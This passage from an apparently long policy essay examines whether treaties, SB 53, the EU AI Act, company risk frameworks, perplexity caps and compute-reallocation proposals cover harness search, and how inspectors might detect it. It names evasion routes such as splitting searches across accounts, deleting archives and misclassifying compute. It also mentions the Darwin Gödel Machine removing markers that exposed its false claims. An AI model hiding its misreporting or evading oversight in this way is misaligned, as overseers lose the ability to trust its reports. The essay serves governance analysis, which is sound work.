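Nobody has measured that ceiling, though, and the treaty would give people a long time to approach it. The halt described in MIRI's report could last decades, and existing models would stay in service throughout, including some whose training exceeded the limit for new ones. The report estimates that training GPT-OSS-120B, the model used in the Meta-Harness text-classification experiment, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the amount above which new training would be illegal. Under the treaty, anyone could keep searching for better harnesses for this model.

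The report acknowledges that new development methods could make the agreement less effective. It also proposes restricting research that makes violations harder to detect, and the draft would let the treaty's agency expand the list of dangerous activities. The agency could add harness searches if they started producing large general gains, but it would then face the enforcement problem that probably made the exemption attractive.

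### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. Whether a new harness counts as such a modification is arguable, but the search for it would add less than a millionth of the threshold to the total. A customer who improves a harness around someone else's model hasn't trained a frontier model, so they aren't a frontier developer under the law.

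For models above the threshold, the law requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must also explain in a public framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer could decide that a harness that greatly increases what the model can do is a substantial modification, or that only new weights are. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and internal use could include running agents with new harnesses.

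The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The count includes pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and other work intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds other components to the model. A harness fits more naturally among those components, although a generous reading of the count could include a harness search that a developer runs before release.

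If the developer later trains the harness's gains into the weights, as in Harness-Zero, the rollouts become training data. The computing that produced them would then presumably count toward the training compute total as synthetic data generation. Whether that computing counts can therefore depend on what the developer does with the rollouts afterwards.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 80,000 times the estimated compute for a harness search.

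Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute, and the criteria include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI applies more directly to harness search. Signatories commit to updating a model's risk report if changes materially undermine the case that its risks are acceptable, and the code gives access to additional tools as an example. A search that gives an agent several powerful new tools could therefore require an update even if the model's weights stay fixed.

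### When companies assess a model again

Several AI companies have published frameworks for managing severe risks. These frameworks set out how and when a developer will test for dangerous capabilities, and how the results affect decisions about development and release, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies revise the frameworks often, and the triggers below come from versions published in 2025.

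Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic carries out a full assessment when a model is notably more capable than the last one it assessed, by an amount equivalent to four times as much effective compute, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other "capability elicitation methods" have accumulated. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and better prompts and tools are standard ways of doing that. Harness improvements therefore count towards the second condition, but a new harness doesn't meet it by itself.

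OpenAI's April 2025 framework comes closest to explicitly covering such loops. It applies to agentic systems that substantially increase the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It also applies to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if those changes mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. A rewritten harness could meet either condition.

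Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version uses a less mechanical criterion: whether later versions of a model have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. A new harness could produce such an increase, but it is unclear whether old weights in a new harness count as a later version of the model.

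So a large enough gain from a harness could trigger a reassessment at all three companies, but mostly through its effects, which somebody has to notice first. If the trigger is a rise in dangerous capability, the company must have tested the new harness on dangerous tasks, and the loop that wrote the harness probably scored it on something else, such as software repair. Reassessing at fixed intervals avoids this problem but can be slow. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so a dozen searches of that length would fit in a six-month interval, though later ones would probably gain less.

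Customers' harnesses are even harder to cover, because the company that trained the model may never see them and the people who wrote them usually have no framework of their own.

### Limits on pre-training loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit, based on how well a model predicts text. The measure is the pre-training loss. For a test text of *N* tokens, it is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each actual next token:

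$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}).$$

Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

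Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and another's splits it into 1,250, the losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would be easy, which seems right, since developers could measure loss per character instead.

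Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to some tokens in any normal text, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with every limit. An auditor would spot this trick, but subtler ones probably exist.

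A harness search doesn't change a model's pre-training loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure describes the raw pre-trained model and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A comparison in Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, shows how much a loss limit could miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

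Replying to Pachocki, Kaplan welcomes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica summarises two of them. A limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and companies could use the pause to find better ways to train. They would have the same incentive to get more out of harness searches, which would be unrestricted and far cheaper. Searches like AlphaEvolve's could also keep finding better training methods throughout the pause.

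Larsen and colleagues call such a stock of unused discoveries an overhang. Progress could jump if the limit ends or someone steals the discoveries. A better harness adds less to this stock because a company can use it without waiting for the limit to rise.

Pachocki had already listed advances outside pre-training among the proposal's weaknesses. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap. They still favour the cap because even an incomplete limit slows progress, and developers could add other limits later. This worry is weaker for search loops because nobody has shown that harness search alone could achieve as much as post-training.

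### Sorting computing by its purpose

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Dean and Larsen of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes limiting what companies use their chips for instead of what their models can do. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The company would then shift computing from capabilities work towards serving customers and safety research.

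In one hypothetical disclosure, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% for customers. In the slowed-down version, it uses 19% for capabilities research and 51% for customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year.

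Dean and Larsen's proposal covers harness search because it doesn't depend on whether weights change. They count computing as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments to improve algorithms and any internal inference (running a finished model) that serves such work. An AI company that searches for a better harness for its own coding agents would have to count the computing used both to propose candidate harnesses and to test them.

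If a customer ran the same search, it would count as serving customers unless the company later trained on the transcripts. A cap is meant to free computing for serving customers, so the proposal could end up supplying more computing for harness searches outside the company. Dean and Larsen recognise the more general danger, since their list of ways to cheat includes using outside computing and misclassifying capabilities work. They recommend that companies state explicitly in their disclosures that they do neither. The disclosures would first go into the frameworks that SB 53 already requires, so that false reporting has consequences.

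A cap on computing also restrains activities least when they need little computing. An H100 running at a tenth of its rated speed would need about 110 hours for the 4 × 10¹⁹ operations of the estimated search, or 2,800 hours if the software recalculated everything at each step. One research job in Dean and Larsen's example log takes 96,000 GPU-hours. A company with a million such chips has 336 million GPU-hours in two weeks, so even 1% of its computing would be enough for 1,200 of the 2,800-hour searches. If the cap were tight, a sensible research manager would probably cut training experiments first and keep the harness searches.

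Somebody also has to say what capabilities work is. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for a definition:

- restricting the computing used for these activities should substantially slow AI progress
- this should still hold if companies relabel their work to escape the definition
- experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity

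A definition that counted everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and partly because outside access to models spreads power and information. They exclude some narrow safety work and narrow product development, but would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI.

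A search for a better general coding agent would probably count under this approach, because such an agent can do AI research. A search for a harness that saves legal memos in the right folder looks more like narrow product development. Many real searches fall between these two. For example, the environment snapshot that Meta-Harness found was a small fix for terminal tasks, but it could help an agent doing almost anything on a computer.

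Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computing as negligible. This makes sense for training experiments, where large gains usually take a lot of computing, but it suits harness search poorly. Hugging Face's legal search brought a large gain on held-out tasks for about $3,000 in evaluations. Ignoring such gains will do little harm to a pacing scheme if they remain narrow, but if cheap searches start to speed up AI research itself, the scheme will not cover some of the progress it is meant to slow.

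Measuring how much of the work AI does might capture searches that GPU-hours miss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. A harness search with an AI proposer barely affects the computing figures, but it could noticeably increase the measured amount of research and development that AI performs.

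### What an inspector could see

Inspectors can look for physical signs of a hidden training run, such as thousands of chips, heavy power use and fast connections between machines. A harness search shows none of these on a noticeable scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that chip monitoring start by checking whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. A harness search runs an existing model, so it would pass this check.

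The search's output is also easy to miss because it is small. A 2,000-token prompt takes up about eight kilobytes, and even a harness of several thousand lines fits in an email. A company could run the search on a rented model in one country and use the result in another. Checking the model's weights wouldn't reveal the search, because it doesn't change them.

The records of the search are much more distinctive, because they show a pattern that ordinary users don't produce. In transcripts from a search like that of Hong and colleagues, about 100 problems would each appear 80 times, five times in each of 16 harnesses, with a score after every attempt. Between batches, another model would read the failures and write code.

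| Activity | Same tasks again and again? | Harness changes between rounds? | Weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Routine testing of a finished model | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Harness search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Rarely | Yes, using forward passes only |

Evolution strategies present the opposite problem from harness search. They count as training under MIRI's definition, but a monitor that recognises training by its backward passes would mistake them for ordinary use, so it would also have to check the weights.

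Dean and Larsen's log would record much of what an inspector needs. For internal inference, it would include the user, the model, the number of tokens and any research jobs the model launched. It would also include the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to retain the data. Without transcripts, an inspector would see a search loop as many requests of similar length from one account, which a busy customer could also send.

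Even with full transcripts, an inspector would find it harder to tell which search loops matter than to find them. The company sorting support messages leaves the same pattern on a smaller scale, and so does any software team that runs its tests after every edit. The inspector would need to separate the important loops from enormous numbers of harmless ones, for example by the number of rollouts or by whether the tasks involve AI research or weapons. A developer could evade a simple count of rollouts by splitting a search among many accounts.

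People inside the company know more than outsiders can learn from monitoring its chips. MIRI's proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research limits, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. An evaluator with that access could read the search archive, which often contains every candidate with its code and scores. Researchers used such an archive to catch the Darwin Gödel Machine removing the markers that exposed its false claims. However, a developer with something to hide can delete the archive once the winning harness is in use.

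### Weights, purpose or capability

A definition of training based on changes to weights is much easier to check than one based on purpose or capability. An inspector can compare a model's weight files from two dates, and if every number matches, nobody trained the model in between.

But the two files can match even when the system has become much better at its work, which is why *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues against checking only the weights. Such a definition can also count trivial changes as training, such as adding 0.5 to one setting in 48 layers, while leaving out a 500-line harness. Thresholds can exclude the trivial changes, but the harness still isn't covered. How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. A treaty against superintelligence can probably tolerate some improvement in existing models. A rule meant to ensure that a deployed agent is still as safe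 as when its developer tested it can't ignore changes outside the weights, because a search can make an agent less safe without touching the weights, as AFlow's did.

Defining such work by its purpose is difficult because one piece of work can have two purposes. A safety team testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the best harness it can find, since a weak one would make the model look safer than it is, and it may well use a search loop to find one. The result is both a better safety test and a more capable attacker. Dean and Larsen's rule counts this as capabilities work, so careful testing would have to share the same limited computing with research. Exempting it would give every company a reason to describe its harness searches as safety tests.

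Measured capability seems to avoid both problems, because a test of the whole system doesn't depend on how or why the developer improved it. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat simulations in which novices attempt a long sequence of steps with and without a model, which comes close to measuring what regulators care about. But a model has no single capability score. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning less or more work on the agent's scaffolds, tools and prompts. In the HarnessFlow experiments, changing the harness shifted one model's average score by about 11 points.

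A regulator therefore has to decide which harness to use in the test. If it uses a standard one, the rule doesn't account for harness search. If developers must use the best harness they can find, the assessment becomes a search loop, and its result goes out of date when someone finds a better harness. A developer could also comply on the day of release and exceed the limit a month later because a customer built a better harness.

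Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that restricting the creation of overly capable models is a bad way to slow development, because companies keep accumulating better algorithms in the meantime. This is a strong objection to using capability limits to pace development, but a much weaker one to using capability to decide when to reassess a system that people already use.

The three definitions therefore suit different rules. A definition based on changes to weights is reasonable for limits on large training runs, where an inspector needs something to check. One based on purpose makes more sense inside a few large companies, where auditors can read the logs. A change in what the whole system can do, with the harness it actually uses, is probably the best trigger for reassessment.

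Such a trigger need not require much compute. A developer could keep a fixed set of tests for dangerous capabilities and refusals, and run them whenever a search replaces the harness of a widely used agent. Running 100 tests five times each takes 500 rollouts, about a sixteenth of the number Hong and colleagues used to find a harness.
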